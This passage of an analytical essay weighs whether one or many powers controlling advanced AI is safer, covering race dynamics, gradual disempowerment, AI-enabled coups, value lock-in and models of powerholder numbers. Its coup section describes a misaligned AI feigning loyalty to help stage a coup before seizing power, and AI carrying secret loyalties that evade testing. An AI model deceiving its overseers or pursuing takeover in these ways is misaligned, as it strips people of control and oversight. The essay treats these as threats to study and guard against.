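Rendall and colleagues, however, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements do not suggest a race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that American talk of a race will start one. Public behaviour is weak evidence of what a government is doing in secret, but it suggests there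 may still be time to avoid the worst kind of race between the two countries. The three leading American companies would still keep competing with each other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to race hard so that it could later use part of its lead to make AI safe. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, because a leader can choose complete safety, but only if its advantage is at least as large as e. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan relies on China not attacking while it falls behind, and on an American government that would use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is interested in doing so, and they add that an American monopoly could help a dictator come to power there.

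Rivals can also cooperate while they compete. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, which would reduce their number (n), or building trust, which would reduce the enmity between them (e). Rendall and colleagues put more hope in sharing safety research, because no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing needs no inspections and little trust. It works less well if the safety method slows down its users, because a country in a close race could choose not to use it.

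### What could competition destroy after the race?

Even if all the powers got through the race with AI that obeyed them, they would still compete for wealth and influence, and the winners might be those that gave up the most to win. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a population of digital minds in which some spend part of their resources on enjoyment and others spend everything on growth and reproduction. The second group would eventually outnumber the first. If unconscious programs could do the same work with fewer resources, competition might also favour minds that replaced parts of themselves with such programs, until nobody was left to experience anything. Bostrom later called this a "Disneyland with no children".

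Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, calls such situations multipolar traps. Each competitor can gain an advantage by sacrificing something it values, but once everyone has done so, nobody is ahead and all are worse off. In one example, retold in Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, minus $1 for every farm that pollutes the water. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. If only one farm switches off its filter, it earns $999 and the others earn $699. If all the farms switch off their filters, they earn nothing.

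According to Alexander, spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold these traps back, but technology will weaken all three. For example, employers can't make people work around the clock because people need sleep, but software can run without a break.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story of how such a trap could end in extinction. Rival technology companies sell software that can do managers' jobs. Companies that use it make decisions and deals faster, and the rest must copy them or fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from human businesses. They sell people cheap goods, so courts find it hard to identify any harm. By the time people understand the companies are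 not serving them, the factories are too well defended to stop. Production then slowly uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch varies the details of the scenario to show how little they matter. Software might replace the engineers before the managers. Governments might demand better reports, but companies could then move to countries with looser rules, forcing the strict countries to relax theirs or decline. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and different people can take the lead. Shutting down one company or aligning one AI system would therefore not be enough, so Critch would also reduce competitive pressure and create ways for companies to cooperate.

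The story still seems to depend on a failure of alignment. Critch describes the companies' real objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that training has tuned to produce profitable behaviour. A company with properly aligned AI could automate just as completely, trade just as fast and hand its profits to human shareholders. It would have no obvious reason to destroy the air its owners breathe, though pollution might still be profitable if other people bore most of the harm. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, which is far higher than the story alone can justify.

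### From wages to the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its operators asked. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI takes over their work, these forms of influence weaken, even if nobody intends it.

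The process starts when companies replace workers with AI, which is quick to copy, works without rest, and requires no minimum wage or pension contributions. A company that has people supervise every decision will be slower than one that does not. Young people and employers also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon have, which makes people easier to replace.

Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of demand. As wages shrink, so does the share of the economy that responds to what ordinary people want to buy. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages first rise while people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot yet do, then collapse before AI can do everything. A few years of rising wages would therefore not show that the danger had passed.

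The change then affects the state through taxes. Governments now depend on productive citizens for revenue, so they have a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. If most revenue came from AI companies' profits, governments would have less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources. Rulers of rentier states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the population, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. The comparison shows what could happen, but not how often. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is a stable democracy, although it was democratic before it found the oil.

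The last obstacle to a government mistreating its people is its fear that its police and soldiers, who come from the same population, will refuse to shoot or will join a revolt. Replacing them with machines that obey the government would remove this fear.

Correcting one of these changes could make people more dependent on the state. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But the state would then depend less on those people's taxes, and they would live on payments it could threaten to withhold.

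Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy and have little say in how it develops. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

Some of these dangers would also exist under a single world government, which could live on AI profits and replace its soldiers with machines. But competition between states makes it harder to stop people from losing influence. A government can require all the companies competing in its country to keep people in charge, so that none loses by obeying. No authority can impose the same rule on China and the United States. If one country gives up some of the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least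 influence.

### How much do the replies depend on human labour?

The most obvious reply is that competition has so far made people much better off. For most of history, populations grew until most people had barely enough to live on, a situation known as the Malthusian trap. Nintil points out that humanity escaped because innovation during the Industrial Revolution made production grow faster than the population, not because people agreed to have fewer children. People in rich countries now have so few children that underpopulation is a more likely problem than overpopulation.

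Kulveit and colleagues accept that technology has usually improved welfare. They think it did so because earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, so employers still needed people for everything else. The past is therefore a good guide only if advanced AI leaves work that people can do better or more cheaply. In that case, companies will keep bidding for workers and governments will keep needing taxpayers. Otherwise, past gains give little reason to expect wages to hold up.

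People could instead live comfortably on what they own, at least while the state enforces their property rights. But owning shares may not protect their influence if the economy changes faster than they can understand it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

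Competition may also be too weak to eliminate everyone who cares about something besides growth. Nintil argues that Alexander's traps assume nearly perfect competition, which hardly exists. Companies earn more than they need to survive, and workers may prefer an easier job to a better-paid one. People can also foresee a trap, unlike organisms in natural selection. These points are convincing about the present economy, but the choice between jobs protects only people whom someone wants to hire.

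The faster economies grow, the sooner a country that gives up some growth falls far behind its rivals. Suppose one country devotes a tenth of its potential investment to keeping people in charge, and so grows at 2.7% a year while its rival grows at 3%. If they start out equal, the rival needs almost 800 years to become ten times as large. If AI let the rival double its output every year while the first country grew by 90% a year, the same gap would open in about 45 years. Falling behind would destroy the first country only if the rival then conquered it or outbid it for something it could not do without.

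*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether gradual disempowerment would run to completion, because such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. Mass unemployment could bring down governments or cut off investment in AI while people still had the power to change course. This objection is strongest if people lose their jobs well before they lose their votes, their savings and their ability to disrupt the economy, and weaker if wages rise until shortly before they collapse.

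Competitors can also make agreements. Nintil notes that most real dealings are repeated, so each side can punish cheating later, and that rivals sometimes merge. In 2000 the online payment companies PayPal and X.com were competing so fiercely that many PayPal employees worked 100-hour weeks, but both feared a financial crash and agreed to an equal merger. States can also punish one another through trade or force, whatever happens to their workers. But ordinary people punish an employer by striking, which has no effect if the employer does not need them.

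Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems can own and taxing AI revenue to support people. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the wealth lost by following it, and a few countries that refuse to join could undermine the rest. An agreement that binds every country would need some authority to enforce it. Alexander, quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, describes the choice as a trade-off "between discoordination and tyranny", because a central authority can free everyone from multipolar traps, but someone like Stalin might run it.

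## Why might a single dominant power be dangerous?

A single dominant power could end an AI race or enforce a rule on everyone, but no outsider could stop it from doing anything else. How dangerous that is depends on who is in charge, which might be an AI that answers to nobody or a small group of people whose AI does exactly what they want. Solving the alignment problem would remove the danger of an AI that answers to nobody, but it could make the danger from a small group worse.

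### Is one aligned AI enough?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new power-seeking AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect these advocates to improve people's chance of survival.

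Whether they are right depends on how many aligned AIs people would need. Suppose there are ten AIs, and the alignment of each is independent of the others. The probability that none is aligned is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance of at least one. The probability that all ten are aligned is 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in ten billion. The cases in between follow from the binomial formula:

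| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Probability of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% |

Suppose each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single AI then gives humanity a 10% chance of being protected. With ten AIs, the chance that at least two are aligned is about 26%, and the chance that at least three are aligned is about 7%. Ten AIs are therefore safer than one if two aligned AIs can protect humanity, but more dangerous if it takes three.

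The number of aligned AIs people would need depends on what one misaligned AI could do alone. If any one of ten AIs could release a pathogen that killed everyone before the others could respond, people would need all ten to be aligned. If defence is easier than attack, one aligned AI with a fair share of the world's computing power might be enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" of aligned AIs but don't say how many that would be. They add that even if most AIs were misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. But small states can offer their allies votes, bases or minerals, and it is unclear what people could offer superintelligences that do everything better than people can.

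With more AIs, the share that is aligned becomes more predictable, for better or worse. If each of a hundred AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 98% chance that at least five are aligned, but only a 0.2% chance that at least twenty are. If alignment were easier and each AI had a 90% chance, at least half of a group of ten would be aligned more than 99.9% of the time, but all ten would be aligned only 35% of the time.

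These figures assume that the AIs succeed or fail independently, but developers who use similar training methods would probably make similar mistakes. In the extreme case, either all ten AIs are aligned or none is, and ten are as safe as one. If there were a 50% chance of this and a 50% chance that they were independent, the probability of at least one aligned AI would be 38%, and the probability that all ten were aligned would be 5%. Similarity removes much of the benefit of having many AIs if people need only one to be aligned, but it helps a great deal if they need all of them to be.

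In the thought experiment, a lone AI is also as likely to be aligned as one built in a race. If racing makes developers careless, the competitors' chances should be lower. If ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of being aligned, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was. A developer without rivals would then be the safer choice if it could use the extra time to raise its AI's chance of being aligned above 40%.

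Aligned AIs might also fail to protect people from a long war between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if such conflict is likely, a single gamble on one AI could be wiser. Suppose humanity starts with the 65% chance of survival from the table, and conflict then carries a 1% risk of destroying humanity each year. Humanity's chance of survival would fall below 10% after about 186 years. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, this would take almost 1,900 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively prefer several AIs.

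If nine in ten AIs were misaligned, the best choice would be not to build them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention this option, along with finding ways to detect and disable dangerous AIs, but their comparison includes neither.

### How could AI free a ruler from other people?

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares an AI takeover with a takeover by people. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, but in the first the AI is misaligned and acts for itself, while in the second it acts for the small group that controls it.

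Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the longer report that the post introduces, starts from the point that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which Kulveit and colleagues also stress. Anyone planning a coup has to win over enough of these people, and each will hesitate to join unless others do. *Extreme power concentration*, a post by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, points out that loyal AI agents would remove this obstacle because they wouldn't need to be persuaded.

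Forethought describes several ways a few people could gain control of such agents. The head of a government or company could insist that its AI workforce obey them above everyone else. A developer could give AI a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and an AI that helped build its successors could pass that loyalty on. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

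Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person, if AI by then used computation as efficiently as the human brain does. Because the copies would not need to rest, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Until now, large undertakings have needed many human workers. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and employed 130,000 people at its peak. Their employers had to convince them that the work was at least acceptable.

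Forethought expects pressure for AI to obey the law, especially in the armed forces, so AI would not be blindly loyal to leaders by default. But in one of its scenarios, tension with a rival power leads an army to hurriedly replace soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. The danger depends on AI being able to do both physical and mental work, and on institutions handing over that work before deciding whom the AI should obey.

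Such a coup could also happen in a world with several powers, but the dictator would still face foreign armies and have to keep up with foreign economies. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize power first in the country that leads in AI. Afterwards, not even the ruler's allies would be safe, because AI could replace them too.

The two kinds of takeover could also happen one after the other. A misaligned AI that pretended to be loyal might help someone stage a coup and later seize power for itself. Fear of this could deter some people from using AI to take power, according to 80,000 Hours, but reliable alignment would remove that deterrent.

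### How likely is rule by a very small group?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably carries out its controllers' intentions. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk from such cases at about 12%. The estimate excludes control by larger groups, such as a ruling party with a few thousand influential members.

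The two largest routes both involve governments, with either an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI or the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

These numbers are mostly judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make the guesses consistent, but it is not evidence that they are right. The ranking of the routes seems more useful than the total because readers can judge the reasons for it.

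The two largest routes need different defences. Courts, legislators and officials might stop an elected leader who conspired with a company. They could do little about a foreign autocracy, whose leaders already face few checks and would not need a coup at home. Only other powers could hold it back, which is a strong argument for keeping several powers, or at least for making sure that any single dominant one is democratic. China, the most obvious candidate for this route, had only about a fifth as much computing power for AI as America in 2025.

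Power might also remain widely distributed. 80,000 Hours notes that AI could speed up AI research only weakly, so that no developer gains a large lead. Voters, journalists, civil servants and most of today's powerful people would lose from a takeover, so they have reason to resist one if they notice it in time.

### What happens to mistakes when there are no rivals?

A dominant power could do great harm even if its leaders meant well, because there would be fewer ways to discover and correct their mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that if power is concentrated, the people who shape the future will probably hold fewer value systems among them.

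Foreign countries can preserve knowledge that a government suppresses. In 1948 the Soviet Union banned the teaching of genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity. Geneticists elsewhere carried on, so Soviet biologists could learn from their discoveries when Lysenko lost his influence in the mid-1960s. If Stalin had ruled the world, there might have been no foreign geneticists to learn from.

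Outsiders can also remove a government by force. The Khmer Rouge, whom 80,000 Hours cites as an example of unchecked power, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Their rule ended when Vietnam invaded. But China had supported them, so rivalry between states also helped keep the regime in power.

Competition exposes some mistakes better than others. A country with a false theory of crop breeding will have poor harvests, and a country with bad weapons may lose a war. But a country that mistreats powerless people or animals may suffer no such loss, and may even gain an advantage if the mistreatment is profitable. Even then, rival countries give people somewhere to flee and something to compare their own country with, which Bostrom thought people under a bad singleton would lack.

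A dominant power could try to replace these outside influences by allowing dissent and letting regions experiment. But its rulers would have to choose to do this, and they could end the experiments whenever the results embarrassed them. Waiting for a dictator to die might not help either. 80,000 Hours warns that a government run by AI could preserve the dictator's values permanently, and AI surveillance could make organised opposition much harder.

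### Could a dominant power restrain itself?

A dominant power does not have to be a tyranny. It could be a democratic world republic, as Bostrom suggested, with elections, independent courts and strong regional governments, or a coalition whose members check one another.

A single dominant power would have less reason to weaken the checks on its own power than a country with rivals. Forethought expects competition to drive the automation of armies, and in its military scenario a foreign threat makes everyone hurry. Without such threats, a government could keep human soldiers and officials even if machines were cheaper and faster. With no rivals to lose to, it would also feel less of the pressure to replace people that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

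This may be the best argument for a single power, but much depends on how it became dominant. If it won a race by automating its army, it would already have replaced its human soldiers. Its leaders would then have to give people back the ability to refuse orders when nobody could force them to.

80,000 Hours acknowledges other benefits of concentrated power. A sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, war between great powers would end, and fewer people would have access to technology for making biological weapons. But it argues that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could also reduce these risks. The struggle to become the dominant power might also make everyone more reckless.

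80,000 Hours is not very convinced that a completely secure ruler would be less cruel. Autocrats torture dissidents and restrict speech partly to stay in power, so a ruler certain to keep power would have less reason to do either, but spite and fanatical beliefs would remain. People who seize power illegally are also likely to have other bad traits. And if rulers felt secure only because robots and constant surveillance made resistance hopeless, their subjects would hardly be free.

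### What would keep the limits in force?

Today, a leader who wants to break a constitution usually needs many people's help. According to the EuroSafeAI post, democracies prevent coups more through professional norms, people in many places who can block an order, and a shared sense of which authority is legitimate than by setting one armed force against another, as autocrats do. These safeguards all depend on the plotter needing many people to cooperate. If AI removes that need and there are no foreign rivals, a dominant power would have to create new checks deliberately.

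Some of these checks would apply to the AI itself. The post suggests building AI that follows the law rather than simply obeying its operator, and requiring several parties to approve important actions. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that auditors search AI for secret loyalties, and that security be strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with the AI.

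If authority is divided so that five bodies must all approve an order, a single honest one can block it. Suppose each has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order. If they decide independently, all five will approve it only about 0.03% of the time. But if they all rely on the same AI for advice, they may all make the same mistake, and the risk could be as high as 20%.

80,000 Hours illustrates this weakness with a fictional story. The American government merges its AI projects under a council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex, holds three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict that the economy will collapse and China will overtake the United States. Citizens consult their own AI advisers, most of which come from the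 two merging companies, and are told that the merger is in the national interest. The proposal fails. The council still exists and no one has staged a coup, but the people who are supposed to check Apex depend on it for information.

Independent access to good AI would therefore matter as much as formal powers. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best systems. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check what politicians say against the evidence and their past statements. That would make the public harder to deceive, but people would still need a way to remove a leader who ignores them.

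The EuroSafeAI post also proposes AIs with different allegiances that check one another, an idea it takes from James Madison, who wanted ambition to counteract ambition in the American constitution. This would give a single power some of the benefits of having several, but it would also bring back the earlier problems, since the AIs might share a flaw or make a deal with one another.

The choice of overseer matters too. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. By nonplus's estimates, most of the risk involves a head of government, so oversight controlled by the president or prime minister alone could do more harm than good. Forethought wants legislatures to have their own technical experts.

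Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. It expects some to be harder to remove than others, and thinks that many leaders would never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. But even a small chance of failure adds up over time. If the limits on a dominant power had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, there would be a 63% chance of a collapse within a thousand years. Countries today can sometimes recover from a dictatorship with help from abroad, but under a single power there would be no other country to provide it.

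One way to make the limits last would be to keep the government dependent on people. If human soldiers, engineers and officials still held essential jobs, they could stop an illegal order by refusing to work. A dominant power could accept the disadvantages of this more easily than a country in a race, but its leaders would have to want to be restrained. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders should support strong protections while they do not know who will win, but that reason disappears once one of them has won.

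## Does it matter for the far future how many people hold power?

Even if people keep control of AI and avoid a catastrophic war, someone will have to decide how to use the resources of the solar system, and eventually perhaps of distant galaxies. One person, a few thousand or everyone alive might make those decisions, and the number could affect how good the future is for as long as civilisation lasts.

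A powerholder is a person whose values have real influence on how the future's resources are used. The number of powerholders can differ greatly from the number of poles. A democratic world republic has one pole and billions of powerholders, while a world split between two absolute dictators has two of each.

### Why might an early distribution of power last?

In the past, rulers died, their heirs had different goals, and foreign enemies or disloyal officers brought regimes down. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could remove these causes of change. The philosopher William MacAskill retells the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of Forethought's "Better Futures" series.

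A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution would first train an AI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would then put this AI in charge of the police and the army, which could consist of machines that do not age or change sides. Copies of the AI's weights in several places would protect it against accidents. The machines' goals might shift as they learned from experience, so the government would reload the original AI from time to time to check them. No foreign power would be left to interfere.

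Several powers could also make their arrangements permanent. Two countries could build armies that obey a treaty between them, if each could verify the other's machines. If star systems are far easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely.

Rulers' values could last even without a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Rulers might also design the next generation, digital or biological, to share their values, and a population designed to approve of its government would never rebel.

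None of this technology has to exist when a regime takes power. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But if each period lasts twice as long as the one before, a regime needs 27 of them to survive a billion years. Even with a 95% chance of getting through each one, it would have only a 25% chance of getting through them all.

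The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of value lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software can also last forever but still decays. Hanson also doubts that AI would improve fast enough for one power to take over, and thinks that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this century may be the most important in history, and describes his own main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

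The stored original answers part of Hanson's objection, because no company can consult a perfect copy of its founder. But a perfect copy may not know how to apply its goal to new circumstances. An AI that enforced today's American constitution might have to decide whether a digital person with a thousand copies gets a thousand votes. The constitution offers no guidance on this, and the AI's answer would greatly change society.

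Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, which doesn't require a frozen society. A regime could rewrite its laws repeatedly and still leave the world very different from what another regime would have made of it. MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

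### Would any ruler find the right values in the end?

The number of powerholders would hardly matter if everyone who thought carefully enough came to the same correct view of what is good, and acted on it. A dictator with superintelligent advisers would then arrive at the same future as a world parliament. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against this view in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), though they found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts held it.

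People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. But with advanced technology, someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss, while someone who thinks people should get what they want might find those minds nearly worthless, because the minds want so little. More reflection could drive the two further apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot will be close together after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles.

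Past moral progress is also a poor guide to the future, because many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens, of which people slaughter some 200 million a day, cannot do any of these things, and neither could digital workers designed to enjoy servitude.

If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange or demanding that a ruler would ignore them or prefer not to learn them. If there are none, people who start with different moral views need not reach the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them. AI advisers would correct factual errors, but a ruler could choose advisers who never questioned his basic aims, as politicians often do.

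These disagreements matter so much only because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If a peaceful, prosperous world of happy people were nearly as good as any world could be, many different rulers could bring it about.

### The chance of including someone with the right values

If powerholders don't converge, a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* presents a model of this, which MacAskill suggested. It divides powerholders into three types:

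- Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist figures who help others towards enlightenment, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. The model treats these as the right values.
- Rivals want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched space.
- Easygoers, by far the largest group, want a good life in this part of the universe and care little about the rest.

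After an intelligence explosion, an auction distributes the resources of space. The easygoers bid for the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, and the others buy the distant ones cheaply. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, equally rich on average, the future achieves this share of its possible value:

B / (R + B)

If there are no bodhisattvas, the value is zero. Let each powerholder independently have a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. With N powerholders, the expected share is

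p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance of having at least one bodhisattva or rival, and the fraction before it is the average share that bodhisattvas get when there is one. If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
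| 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

Replacing one world dictator with two raises the expected share from 0.01% to 0.02%. In this model, having several poles therefore raises the share very little unless many people share power inside them. Beyond 100,000 powerholders, the average stops rising, and adding more only makes the result more predictable. A million powerholders would include about a hundred bodhisattvas and a hundred rivals, so the share would nearly always fall between 40% and 60%.

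Nobody knows the real rates. Forethought guesses that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of that smaller group start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives a range from one person in four to one in a million. If every power of ten in that range is about equally likely, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds roughly the same value, until the gains stop somewhere between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

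The number of rivals matters at least as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 10,000 is an altruist, altruists will make up only about one in a thousand of the people whose wants grow in proportion to their resources. If the same held for bodhisattvas, their expected share would level off with only a few dozen powerholders, at 0.1% instead of 50%. Great wealth might also turn easygoers into rivals, since someone who has everything on Earth may start to want galaxies as collector's items. Today's rich offer little cause for optimism, since billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

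### Paying for what everyone values a little

Having many powerholders could still be valuable even if most of them were rivals, as long as they had some values in common. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, so without an agreement, everyone makes copies. But if they all agree to create civilisations, each person benefits from a million galaxies, each worth a thousandth as much to them as a galaxy of their own copies. This makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

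To put this generally, let person i's utility be

uᵢ = xᵢ + m × y

where xᵢ is spending on that person's private aims, y is everyone's total spending on the shared good, and m is how much the person values the shared good relative to the private one. Someone who keeps one unit of resources gets 1. If all N people contribute one unit, each gets N × m. The agreement is therefore worth making only if N is at least 1/m. If m is a thousandth, it takes a thousand people.

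Forethought treats every power of ten for m, from a millionth to 1, as equally likely. A group of ten would then have a 17% chance of being large enough. The chance would be 50% for a thousand people, 67% for 10,000 and 100% for a million.

People won't necessarily keep an agreement that makes them all better off, because each would prefer to keep their own galaxy while everyone else contributed. Governments have usually solved this problem with taxes, and AI might not make a voluntary alternative work. People could even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute. Forethought therefore wants power to be widely distributed under a government that can tax, and warns against a world of millions of independent states. Under the model, it is better to have many powerholders but few poles, unless the poles can bind one another to contribute.

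With other preferences, spreading power can reduce the resources that go to the shared good. Suppose everyone wants one galaxy for private use and would devote anything beyond that to the shared good. A dictator with a million galaxies would keep one and devote the other 999,999 to the shared good, while a million people with one galaxy each would keep them all unless they could agree to give some up. If people instead devote a fixed fraction of their resources to moral aims, as many donors seem to do now, neither the number of powerholders nor an agreement between them makes any difference.

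A larger group may also choose a worse good to fund. If a billion people in a population of ten billion belonged to one nation and valued its glory a hundred times as much as a good that all humanity shares, they would do better by making a deal among themselves to fund that glory. Only a tenth as many people would contribute, but each would value the result a hundred times as much. People might even pool their resources to fund something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

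According to one unusual argument, even a dictator would fund shared goods. If the universe is vast, it may contain many agents who reason as the dictator does. Evidential decision theory says that people should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. If the dictator funded something widely valued, that would be evidence that these other agents were doing the same, so the benefits would seem large for the amount spent. Even a 1% correlation between the dictator's choices and theirs might matter across so many agents. The number of powerholders on Earth would then matter much less. But the argument depends on two large assumptions: that the dictator accepts a disputed theory of decision-making and believes these distant agents exist.

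### Equals who disagree

The models so far treat people's values as fixed, but powerholders might improve one another's values. A dictator's companions depend on him for everything and have little reason to tell him he is wrong. A few dozen powerholders with different ideologies could argue as equals, if they chose to spend time together rather than with flattering AIs. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

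A larger group might also include someone who understood a kind of good that everyone else had missed. People without power could have the same insight, but they might lack the AI needed to develop it or be afraid to argue for it. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"*, similarly suggest that an ordinary society with both fierce campaigners for justice and kind, empathetic people may be more likely to reach the right moral answers.

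This benefit also has a limit. Some powerholders might order their AIs to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people would do this. A group of 10,000 would probably include at least one such person, and after that, including more people who champion rare values would add little.

### One person who ruins everything

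More powerholders also means more chances of including someone terrible. Forethought adds a type called a destroyer to the first model. A single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero, for example by starting a wasteful race to grab space or by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. As a "wild guess", the rate of destroyers lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, with each power of ten equally likely. If the rates of bodhisattvas and rivals stay at 1 in 10,000, the results are:

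| Powerholders | Chance of at least one destroyer | Expected share of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 31% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | 22% |
| 100,000,000 | 98% | 1% |

When only a few people hold power, probably none of them is a bodhisattva, so adding another person puts little at risk. Once the group includes a bodhisattva, adding more people mainly risks losing the good that the bodhisattva would do.

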